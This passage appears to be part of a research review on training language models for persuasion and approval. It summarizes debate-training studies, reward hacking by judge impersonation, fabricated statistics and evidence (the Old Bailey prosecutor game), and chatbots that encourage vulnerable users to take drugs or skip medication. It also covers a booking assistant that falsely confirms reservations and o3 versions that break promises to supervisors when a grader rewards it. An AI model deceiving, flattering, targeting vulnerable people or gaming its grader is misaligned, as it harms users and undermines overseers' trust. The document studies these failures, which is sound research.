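The models' earlier training toward honesty helped too. Models defending a wrong answer sometimes admitted it was wrong, which makes a judge more accurate without improving the debate. The researchers worked hard to reduce these concessions, and they say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. The advantage may also come from believing the position being defended, whether or not it is true. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models persuaded best when they defended positions they held.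 A debater that has just read the story will usually believe the right answer, but a model that wrongly believed Saturday closures cut asthma could have the same advantage when arguing that they do.

Finally, the judges relied heavily on the debaters for information. When Khan and colleagues used the same model for judges and debaters and gave them the same information, debate did worse than ordinary prompting on nine of ten benchmarks.

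Debate can still help people when there is no hidden text to quote. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, with no selection among drafts. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate, but did not change significantly after a consultancy (51.3 to 48.8 percent). The starting figures are low because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be chance.

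### From selecting arguments to training debaters

Arnesen and colleagues report that an early attempt by Anthropic (2023) to train debaters through self-play, with a model arguing against copies of itself, did not significantly improve accuracy.

Their own attempt succeeded on a small scale. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on pairs of its own speeches to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in the side it argued for. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned so that it no longer agreed with consultants by default. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 percent, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant in the same way raised its success rate with the judge from 36 to about 50 percent but had no clear effect on accuracy. Accuracy had fallen for Khan and colleagues, whose judge was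 more inclined to agree with consultants, so this result fits the ceiling explanation.

After training, the debater's speeches contained 96 percent more quoted words. The trained consultant used 70 percent fewer quotations, though this trend was barely significant, and 98 percent of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The debaters' gains carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98 between their win rates under the two judges. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned exploits that worked on one judge. Consultancy is close to ordinary training on human approval, which Wen and colleagues found can make wrong answers more convincing.

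*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result from full RL. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained to solve competition mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Without an opponent, the solver soon learned to exploit the scoring by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90 percent of its outputs contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse.

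In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent when it trained alone and 77.3 percent when an answer checker replaced the judge. The more important difference was that accuracy in the debate version then held up through many more training steps.

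The critic kept the solver honest but had no similar check on its own honesty. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but the critic still learned to quibble over the wording of problems. It also almost stopped conceding that a solution was right, although it was instructed to confirm correct ones. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's decisions, but the solver began to use capital letters, bold type and accusations in its replies.

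This matters for persuasion because the critic's only job was to persuade. Debate training protected the answers, as Kenton and colleagues intended, but some of the arguments about those answers got worse. The researchers expect subjective questions to be harder than mathematics, which has right answers that a judge can partly check. Other versions of debate can fail altogether. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models in a related game, and the models learned degenerate strategies.

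Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic on fixed solutions, rewarding it only for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, even though a separate run showed that the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Convincing the judge was harder than knowing the answer, and a critic that may argue only for the truth has fewer ways to persuade a judge that is inconsistent or resists changing its verdict.

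## Training on audience choices and on human approval

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic earned its reward by getting the judge to reject a solution. Training on human feedback usually rewards something easier, such as getting people to pick the model's message over another one, rate it highly or mark it as correct. These reactions are different from a change in belief. A resident who already wants the high street closed can give the group's appeal a thumbs-up without changing their answer on the 100-point scale, while a shopkeeper can dislike the appeal and still become less sure of her view. A model trained only on approval might learn to please supporters without persuading anyone.

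The experiments on human approval range from one brief round of fine-tuning to a long RL run at OpenAI. They also differ in their models, tasks and rewards, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of optimization strength.

### One round of imitating winners

The lightest training is in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. They told the models to stay faithful to the source. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 people, each based on a short character sketch, who picked the message they would buy from, vote for or like. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model with a single pass through the winning messages.

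This is rejection fine-tuning with two drafts and one round. In a second version, which El and Zou call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of the messages.

Choosing the better of two drafts adds at most 0.19 nats of KL divergence, so it applies very light optimization pressure. The gains in score were small too. If an audience ranked messages consistently, the better of two drafts would beat a fresh draft two thirds of the time. The trained models beat the originals between 50.1% and 57.5% of the time. Members of a simulated crowd of 20 disagree with each other, which lowers the highest win rate possible, but the training probably still achieved less than choosing the better of two drafts would have.

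El and Zou then had GPT-4o check messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for several kinds of problem.

| Problem | Model | Before training (%) | Trained on winners (%) | With text feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
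| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement in social media posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rows show an increase. The exception is Llama's social media posts, which the audience liked more after training even though fewer of them contained disinformation.

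The relative increases sound much larger than the absolute ones. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by 57 percent, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about 15, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper's margins of error come from running the checker three times, so they don't account for random variation in the messages the model wrote. The increase in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 41, or 49 with text feedback, is less likely to be chance.

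The headline figures also need some care because they combine results from different models. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales, from the Llama model trained on winners, with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, from the one trained with text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

The labels are also broader than they sound. "Disinformation" meant any number that did not appear in the source, so a correct figure from the model's general knowledge would count, while a false claim without a number would not. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The populism label was based on charged language such as "take back", which a candidate can use without saying anything false.

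### How much the misleading messages could have won

The rates limit how much these problems can have contributed to the models' success. With text feedback, Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose by 0.32 percentage points, so even if every extra misleading pitch won a sale that it would otherwise have lost, this would explain only 0.32 points of the model's 5.93-point gain. In Qwen's social media posts, the extra disinformation could explain at most 3.1 points of the 7.5-point gain.

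So the problems that these checks detected did not account for most of the gains in those two cases. Better reasons might explain the rest, but a livelier style or vague puffery might just as well. One trained pitch, for example, praised a watch case's "high-quality materials", although the product description contained nothing about them. El and Zou did not measure argument quality, so the cause of the remaining gains is unknown.

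Populism is different because it was already common before training. Among Qwen's campaign statements, training on winners raised the rate of populist language by 3.3 points while the model gained 2.4 points in votes, so populist language could in principle account for the whole gain. This matches the earlier example of a common exploit with a small advantage, which spreads even under the lightest selection.

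Training on winners raised Qwen's sales by only 0.08 points. If the increase in its misrepresentation was real, it did not win customers and looks more like the hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues describe.

Selection alone probably can't explain the increase in invented numbers in Qwen's social media posts either. The share of posts containing them rose by a factor of 2.4, and best-of-2 selection can at most double it. The excess over two is small enough to be chance, but even a doubling would require posts with invented numbers to win nearly every comparison, which is implausible. More likely, the fine-tuned model learned something broader than the winning posts, perhaps a general tendency to use precise figures.

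### A different audience and a human one

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models became at least as popular with this audience on most tasks. Misrepresentation and populism again rose, by an average of 18 and 19 percent respectively in relative terms. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

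Under training on winners, Qwen's disinformation in social media posts rose by 139 percent with the first audience but fell by 12 percent with the second. The model, method and number of drafts were the same, so the difference appears to come from what the training rewarded rather than from its strength. Part of it must be noise, however. An untrained model has not been trained on either audience's choices, so its rate should be the same in both experiments, yet untrained Qwen's rate was 1.66 percent in one and 2.70 percent in the other. Untrained Llama's rates were 7.78 and 5.86 percent, a gap larger than the fall in its rate after training on winners. Llama's exception may therefore be due only to a first batch that happened to contain more disinformation, but it is not evidence that the training made its posts less accurate.

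El and Zou showed 38 human participants pairs of pitches for 49 products. In each pair, the original Llama wrote one pitch and Llama trained with text feedback wrote the other. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly what the simulated audience had predicted. The reported significance test somewhat overstates the certainty because it treats all 925 choices as independent, even though each person made many of them.

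This shows that a gain from training on simulated customers can carry over to real ones, but not that the misleading content carried over too. At the rates in the table, about one of each model's 49 pitches would have misrepresented its product, so people must have preferred the trained model's pitches mainly for other reasons. They chose which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy, and nobody measured whether their opinion of the product had changed.

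This study hardly varies optimization strength. It compares untrained models with models trained once, and its two methods differ in what the model learns from, not in how long it trains. The study is evidence against the idea that very light optimization rewards only better arguments, but the absolute changes are small except for populism and perhaps Qwen's posts.

### When people are the judges

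Wen and colleagues had found a much bigger effect a year earlier, using RL and human judges. Their two models each had about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

They used two rewards for the questions. The first, which they call task-specific, came from a reward model trained to predict whether people would judge an answer right, given the argument for it. The second came from a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. They didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for them. They had noticed that people check programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

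After training, 35 freelancers judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing which model had written what. The freelancers could read the passage and had three minutes for each question. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate before and after RL | Wrong outputs accepted before and after RL |
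|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved under any of the three rewards. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up choosing the wrong one of two possible answers more than half the time.

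These figures also reveal where the extra approval came from. When judges accept more wrong outputs, both their approval rate and their error rate go up. When they accept more right ones, approval goes up but errors go down. If correctness stays the same, the rise in accepted wrong outputs is therefore

(rise in approval + rise in error rate)/2.

For programs this gives 14.4 points, which is the entire gain in approval. For questions with the general reward it gives 8.4 of the 9.4 points. For questions with the task-specific reward it gives 10.8 points, but approval rose by only 6.0, so the judges must also have accepted fewer right answers. The calculation is approximate because correctness changed slightly, but it implies that almost none of the gain in approval came from better answers. If winning acceptance for a wrong answer counts as an exploit, then exploits account for most of these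 gains.

The freelancers used their full three minutes with both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the result. Most judges, between 71 and 90 percent depending on the reward, made more errors after RL, rather than only a gullible few.

Judging an answer to be right is much closer to believing it than giving it a "like" is. But Wen and colleagues did not ask people for their opinion before they read the argument, so the study measured acceptance, not change in belief. For questions, it used a task-specific reward that favoured arguments people would believe and a general reward that favoured replies people would prefer. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 24 points under both. Apparently, a model can become better at creating false beliefs even when it is rewarded only for replies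 that people like.

### The tactics the models learned

Wen and colleagues read the judges' explanations to find out what had fooled them. Both the original and the trained model made up evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing, while the original's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with fabricated statistics about the economic benefits of open access, and the judge wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

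It also picked real passages that seemed to support its answer, and even judges who looked them up had trouble catching this. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, but after RL it defended the same answer throughout. Its reasoning still contained mistakes about cause and effect, but they were subtler and judges noticed them less often.

The programmer model changed in a similar way. Judges wrote three to five tests for each program. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them, although these tests were not part of its training, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's full set, compared with 58.3 percent for the original model's program. The trained model's wrong programs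 also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, and judges who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Counting fabrications would miss much of this change, because they were common from the start and RL made them more effective by combining them with a consistent argument and fewer visible slips. In the earlier worked examples, an exploit had a fixed payoff and optimization only made it more common. A base model that fabricates clumsily may look harmless when people test it, and its fabrication rate would then be a poor guide to what the trained model can get people to believe.

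### The same method with a reward for correctness

Wen and colleagues also ran RL with a reward for the right answer, or for passing every test in the benchmark, and this time correctness rose. On 160 of the original 250 questions and problems, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than under the approval rewards. Judges of the programs became more confident and better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

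The judges of the answers to questions chose "unsure" more often. The reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so training did not favor better accompanying arguments, and the arguments were generally unconvincing.

This is strong evidence against the claim that RL makes models misleading no matter what it rewards. It is weaker evidence about how a persuasive model would behave under an honest reward, because this reward didn't depend on convincing anyone. Wen and colleagues also didn't match the two kinds of run by KL divergence or by gain in score, so the runs may have differed in optimization strength as well as in reward.

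The main experiment measures each model only before and after RL, so it doesn't show how acceptance of wrong answers changed during training. Acceptance might have risen steadily, stayed flat for most of the run and then jumped, or even fallen at first, as the claim about light pressure would predict.

### Ratings from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, over repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers then trained the model using the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings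 stopped rising.

Selection compounds over successive rounds, so it is much stronger than a single choice between two drafts. With perfect imitation, three rounds of keeping the best sixteenth could make a kind of reply up to 4,096 times as common. This limit doesn't strictly apply to KTO, the method actually used, because KTO also pushes the model away from the bad examples. However, a version that only imitated the good examples gave similar results, though it was slower and less reliable.

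Williams and colleagues built four settings in which a harmful reply would earn a higher rating:

- Users asked a therapy chatbot to support something they badly wanted to do, such as gamble or take drugs.
- Users asked for a booking, and the booking tool failed without their seeing it.
- Users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as skip their medication, and asked for advice.
- Users asked political questions in a way that gave away their own views.

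At the start, almost all of the model's behaviour was good, apart from some of its advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. The therapy chatbot stopped mentioning the dangers of what users wanted to do and began encouraging them to do it. When a chef who had promised to stay off heroin after an overdose asked about taking a little to get through a critic's visit, the trained model called it a great idea. The booking assistant told a couple that it had reserved their anniversary table even though the reservation system was down. In the political conversations, the model flattered users' opinions from the beginning, and by the end it agreed with even the most extreme ones.

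This fits compounding better than a long safe period followed by a sudden collapse. Unlike in the previous studies, the rounds vary optimization strength within one experiment. But Williams and colleagues tracked the ratings and a few harmful behaviours, not the overall quality of the advice, so their curves can't show whether the first round or two also improved the good replies.

The settings also make the exploits more rewarding than in ordinary use. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky action always had a good experience, at least in the short term. The study is therefore evidence that models trained for approval learn a harmful way to earn it when one exists. It does not measure how often real users reward such behaviour, since Williams and colleagues did not test their models on people.

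### Pleasing someone without persuading them

Only some of these behaviours are persuasion. The therapy users already wanted to do the harmful thing and the political users already held their views, so the model got good ratings by agreeing with them, which would not raise a persuasion score. If the high-street group trained a model on thumbs-up ratings from everyone in town, the model might learn to praise the closure to supporters and criticize it to shopkeepers, and the average opinion might not change.

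The booking assistant created a false belief, but only to avoid a bad rating. The risky-advice setting comes closest to persuasion. Users arrived undecided about taking a risk, and those who took it gave higher ratings later in the conversation. Training rewarded those ratings, so the model learned to persuade users by leaving out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share who took the risk. One simulated user with a transplanted organ asked whether it was safe to skip a dose of an anti-rejection drug. The model replied that missing one probably wouldn't matter much, and the user stopped taking the drug.

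Training a model on approval can therefore lead to different exploits than training it on belief change. Training on approval rewards flattery, which works best on people who need no convincing, while training on belief change rewards flattery only if it also changes people's beliefs. Some tactics, such as inventing good news or hiding a risk, can serve either goal. Results about approval are most relevant to persuasion when they involve these shared tactics.

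### Finding the vulnerable few

In the therapy conversations, not every user would realistically reward encouragement to do harm, so Williams and colleagues made most of the simulated users sensible and only a few gullible. They put notes about each user's character in the model's memory. Even when just 2 percent of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else good advice.

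One pair of examples used the same message from a restaurant owner called Mateo, who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The model suggested that he look for the causes of his anger when the notes described him as open to feedback, but told him to shout more often when they described him as easily influenced by the chatbot.

Such a small group can matter because the training uses the best-rated 6.25 percent of conversations as its good examples. If the vulnerable users, who make up 2 percent of the audience, gave the highest ratings of all, they could supply up to a third of those examples.

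The model also learned to target vulnerable users without a note saying they were gullible. In follow-up experiments where half the users were vulnerable, Williams and colleagues replaced the note with a favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. It also learned to identify vulnerable users from their replies alone, though with more mistakes. In that setting, about 75 percent of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20 percent of those with other users.

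Averages can almost completely hide this targeting. If a model misled every vulnerable user and nobody else, checkers would find a problem in 2 percent of conversations, about the same as most rates in El and Zou's social media and sales tests. The models Williams and colleagues trained often did no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. In the residents' group example, a model could similarly send accurate appeals to most of the town and frightening stories to the few people whose earlier replies suggest they frighten easily.

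Removing the worst conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but it could also change the exploit instead of preventing it. When GPT-4o-mini filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a festival pass but worried that subtitles might be tiring. The model agreed that they could be and suggested trying a shorter film first. It didn't lie, but it also didn't mention that the booking system had failed.

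### Learning to follow the grader

All the exploits so far are specific habits, such as inventing statistics or hiding errors. A heavily trained model could also develop a more general habit of reward-seeking, which came up earlier in a toy model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for it in four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a single RL run that trained capabilities and included no safety training.

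Some of these versions reasoned openly about their graders. One answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. Such cases are only suggestive, because a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and it may treat an obvious grader in the prompt as a test. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader preferred one way of writing code and OpenAI's users preferred another, while in the other copy's documents these preferences were swapped. If the copies' code differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

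The conflict between the grader's taste and someone else's is important because a model told only about the grader's taste might reasonably assume that users share it, and follow it to please them.

Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more than the early ones did, whether the grader's opponent was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those opponents against each other, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during training. The trend was strong on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later versions were better at absorbing the documents, or had more room to recall them because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the trend.

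Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, while the other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leadership that wants the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
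|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model was pressured to falsify reports. Both copies of the early version broke far fewer promises than it had before it received the documents, perhaps because so much of the text was about honesty. Because of this side effect, the gap between the copies is more informative than either rate alone.

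The blog post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) checks its method on models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to cheat on tests. The grader's average advantage on one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another. According to the post, these results match Redwood's own impression of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

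Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to measuring heavy optimization at several points in one run. However, its only measure of optimization strength is the stage of training, and the honesty test compares only two stages. The rewards came from coding and similar tasks, with no audience to please or persuade, so the results can't show that a model trained on persuasion would develop the same tendency at the same rate.

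They do suggest that the effect of optimization strength depends on the target. The model's belief about what its grader wanted made a modest difference to its honesty early in training and an enormous one later. Compared with the early version, the late version was more dishonest under one belief and more honest under the other. A persuasion model that behaved the same way might stick to the facts when it expected a fact-checker to score its appeals, but invent accident figures when it thought that only the change in residents' opinions counted.

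## Reinforcement learning on belief change

Training on approval rewards people's reactions to a message, which can improve without anyone changing their mind. In the Old Bailey experiments, Wei and colleagues instead rewarded changes of mind, in a setting where a checker can compare every claim with a written record. Their work is therefore probably the most direct test so far of how messages change under strong optimization for persuasion.

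### The courtroom game

Wei and colleagues turned 1,221 trials from the Old Bailey's records, which cover 1674 to 1913, into games. They used 1,121 for training and 100 for testing. Each game has a numbered list of evidence, such as a constable's testimony about where he found some stolen clothes. The prosecutor model sees the list, but the juror model doesn't. In each of three rounds, the prosecutor writes an argument of about 500 words, and the juror replies with its estimated probability that the defendant is guilty and its reasons.

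Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, played the prosecutors. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played two kinds of juror. The neutral juror initially put the probability of guilt at 50 percent. The stubborn juror started at 10 percent and had instructions to demand "overwhelming, decisive, corroborated evidence" and to discount mere rhetoric.

The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. It told the juror that the prosecutor might leave evidence out, but that any evidence it revealed was true. The juror's instruction is harmless as long as the prosecutor is honest. Once the prosecutor starts inventing evidence, the juror has been told to treat it as true, and the game has no defence lawyer to challenge it.

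The penalty for departing from the base model was weak (β = 0.01) and did little to restrain the model during training. Under the earlier formula for RL, a message that raises the juror's probability of guilt by 5 percentage points would become about 150 times as likely relative to one that leaves it unchanged. A run of 100 steps probably stops well short of that, and the algorithm also rescales the rewards.

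The model that played the juror also audited the transcripts, this time with access to the evidence list. It counted a claim as invented only if the claim asserted a specific new fact, such as a named person, object, document, date or number, that wasn't on the list. Unjustified conclusions and statements that something was missing didn't count. The auditor counted distortions of real evidence separately, as misrepresentation. It was told not to count doubtful cases, so the totals are probably too low.

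### What 100 steps of training did

With the stubborn juror, Qwen3-4B's average belief shift was 0.49 before training and Qwen3-8B's was 0.37, and training raised both to 0.86. The juror started with a 0.10 probability of guilt, so the largest possible shift was 0.90. With the same evidence on record before and after training, the average final probability of guilt for Qwen3-4B rose from 0.59 to 0.96, or from odds of about 3:2 to 24:1.

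Over the same 100 steps, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose much less, by somewhat more than 25 percent. Training mainly made the models use their existing strategies far more often. Apart from invented claims, the tactics that grew most were misrepresentation and belief coercion, such as "I urge you to update your belief".

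In one test case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained Qwen3-4B, acting as prosecutor, first argued mostly from the record. A constable had found the clothes under a bed and had watched one of the defendants, David Gutteridge, unlock the room. The juror's estimate of guilt rose from 10 to 45 percent, and its reply cited the lack of a confession or an eyewitness to the theft. In the next round, the prosecutor introduced a handwritten confession from Gutteridge and surveillance video from a public house. Neither was on the evidence list, and the case dates from 1913 or earlier, before video cameras existed.

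Qwen3-8B did something similar in a forgery case. The juror's belief was already at 92 percent before the final round, but the model still cited three numbered items of evidence that did not exist: a forensic examiner's findings, bank records and a recorded confession. The model was also rewarded for the last few points of belief, and the true evidence may have had little left to add.

As in the earlier example of a common exploit, RL didn't have to discover anything new. Wei and colleagues describe fabrications as increasing throughout training, which gives no sign of an early period when the models only became better at honest argument.

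The results don't show that invented claims account for most of the gain in belief. The training curves cover only the 11 misaligned strategies and the belief shift, and nobody rated whether the honest parts of the arguments also improved. To find out, someone could delete the invented claims from the transcripts and show the rest to a new juror. In the theft case, true evidence could certainly have been used more persuasively. A version of Qwen3-4B that Wei and colleagues also penalized for misaligned tactics raised the juror's belief from 10 to 82 percent in two rounds without citing a note or a video.

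### Why the stubborn juror heard more inventions

After 100 training steps, 73 percent of games against the neutral juror contained at least one invented claim, compared with nearly all games against the stubborn juror. The method and number of steps were the same, so the difference comes from the juror.

One likely reason is that the prosecutor had less to gain with the neutral juror. That juror started at 0.50, so the reward for belief change could never exceed 0.50, and ordinary arguments may have earned much of that. With the stubborn juror, the reward could reach 0.90, but the juror required decisive proof, which many of the records did not contain. As in the earlier situation, once the prosecutor ran out of good reasons, it could persuade the juror further only by adding claims that were not in the record.

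A sceptical audience may force a persuader to argue better if the audience can check what it hears. But if a shopkeeper demands figures on Saturday injuries and can't check them, a model trained to persuade her has a strong reason to make up the figures.

The fixed record may also help explain why these results look so different from those of Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, in which false claims persuaded people no better than true ones. A chatbot arguing about public policy can draw on a huge supply of true facts, but a prosecutor has only a dozen items of evidence, and a forged confession is more persuasive than anything likely to be among them.

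After training on Victorian court cases, both models also invented substantially more details in two settings they had not trained on, and Qwen3-8B's count more than doubled. In the first setting, which had 211 versions, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house by describing five features, such as a garage or a basement. In the second, which had 28, a nutritionist advises a patient on energy levels using up to five facts, some of them false. The nutrition test is narrow because all 28 versions reuse the same five facts, but the two results together suggest that the models had learned something more general than how to invent evidence for court cases.

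### Which tactics went with conviction

Wei and colleagues then looked at which tactics the reward favoured. They collected 8,800 games with the stubborn juror, using both models, the 100 test cases and 44 prompts. The first prompt was the ordinary one, the second listed all 42 strategies as permitted or forbidden, and each of the other 42 told the prosecutor to use only one strategy.

A simple correlation between a tactic and the juror's final belief would mislead, because some cases are stronger than others and some prompts and models persuade better whatever tactics they use. The researchers therefore adjusted both quantities. If x is 1 when a game contains the tactic and 0 otherwise, and y is the final belief, they calculated

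r = Corr(x − a − b, y − a′ − b′),

where a and a′ remove the average effect of the prompt and model, and b and b′ remove the average effect of the case.

Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the highest correlations with belief of all 42 strategies. These tactics also grew most during RL, as the Price equation predicts, since a trait spreads when it correlates with higher reward. Logical appeal and anchoring, which uses a first piece of information as a reference point, also correlated positively with belief. The reward therefore favoured some good reasons as well as some exploits, without distinguishing between them.

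Wei and colleagues conclude that training could favour whichever rewarded behaviour was easiest to find. There may also be more room to increase fabrication than logical argument, because a prosecutor can invent any amount of evidence. A prosecutor that already argues logically in nearly every game can't do so much more often, and a short list of real evidence supports only so many conclusions.

The design could have provided stronger evidence about causes than these correlations do. Comparing games in which the prosecutor was prompted to use false information with games in which it was prompted to use logic would have been close to an experiment, but subtracting each prompt's average removes that comparison. The remaining variation is among games with the same prompt, where the prosecutor chose its tactics partly in response to the juror.

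This could bias the results in either direction. In the forgery case, Qwen3-8B wrote that the probability of guilt was "98% or higher" after the juror had already reached 92 percent. If that is typical, some of the coercion followed high belief rather than causing it. Conversely, if the prosecutor mostly invents evidence when the juror resists, invention would look less effective than it is.

### Whether the models recognized their inventions

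To find out whether the inventions were deception or hallucination, Wei and colleagues took 100 invented claims from each model at steps 0, 50 and 100. They asked the versions of the model from all three steps whether each claim was a fact about the case. One form of the question gave the model only the case and the evidence. The other put the model back in its role as prosecutor, at the point just before it made the claim, and required a truthful answer for the court record.

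Each version of the model more easily recognized claims as false when they came from later in training, which suggests that the fabrications had become more blatant. Later versions also wrongly accepted more of the same claims than earlier versions did. Models made more mistakes when playing the prosecutor than when not. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was hallucination rather than deliberate deception.

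Every claim in this test was supposed to be false, which is a weakness. A model that had only become readier to answer "true" would do worse, even if it could distinguish real evidence from invented evidence as well as before. Including real items from the record would have shown whether that ability or the readiness to answer "true" had changed. Some of the claims may also have been less clearly invented than a surveillance video. The researchers' example is the statement that no one reported seeing a phantom on a certain night, but their own auditing rules don't count statements about missing evidence as inventions.

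Some of the models' written reasoning suggests that they invented evidence to suit their argument rather than misremembering it. Before its last speech in the forgery case, Qwen3-8B listed the kinds of evidence that would remove any remaining doubt, and then supplied them. It never wrote that the items were made up, though, so its reasoning doesn't show whether the model knew this.

Whether the persuader believes its own false claim matters for finding a remedy, but not much for the audience. A juror who wrongly believes the defendant confessed has the same bad reason to convict whether or not the prosecutor believes it too.

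### Training that seemed to improve the arguments

Other researchers have trained models on similar rewards and described the results much more favourably. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) starts from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender who can't lie influences a rational receiver by choosing what information to reveal or withhold. Cheng and You trained Llama-3.2-3B to argue for about 2,700 claims from online debates and similar sources, and rewarded it for moving a listener, played by a language model, up a seven-point scale of support.

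The table gives the average rise in support after three rounds, under two RL algorithms. The persuader trained only against the Llama listener.

| Listener | Before RL | After RL (PPO) | After RL (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

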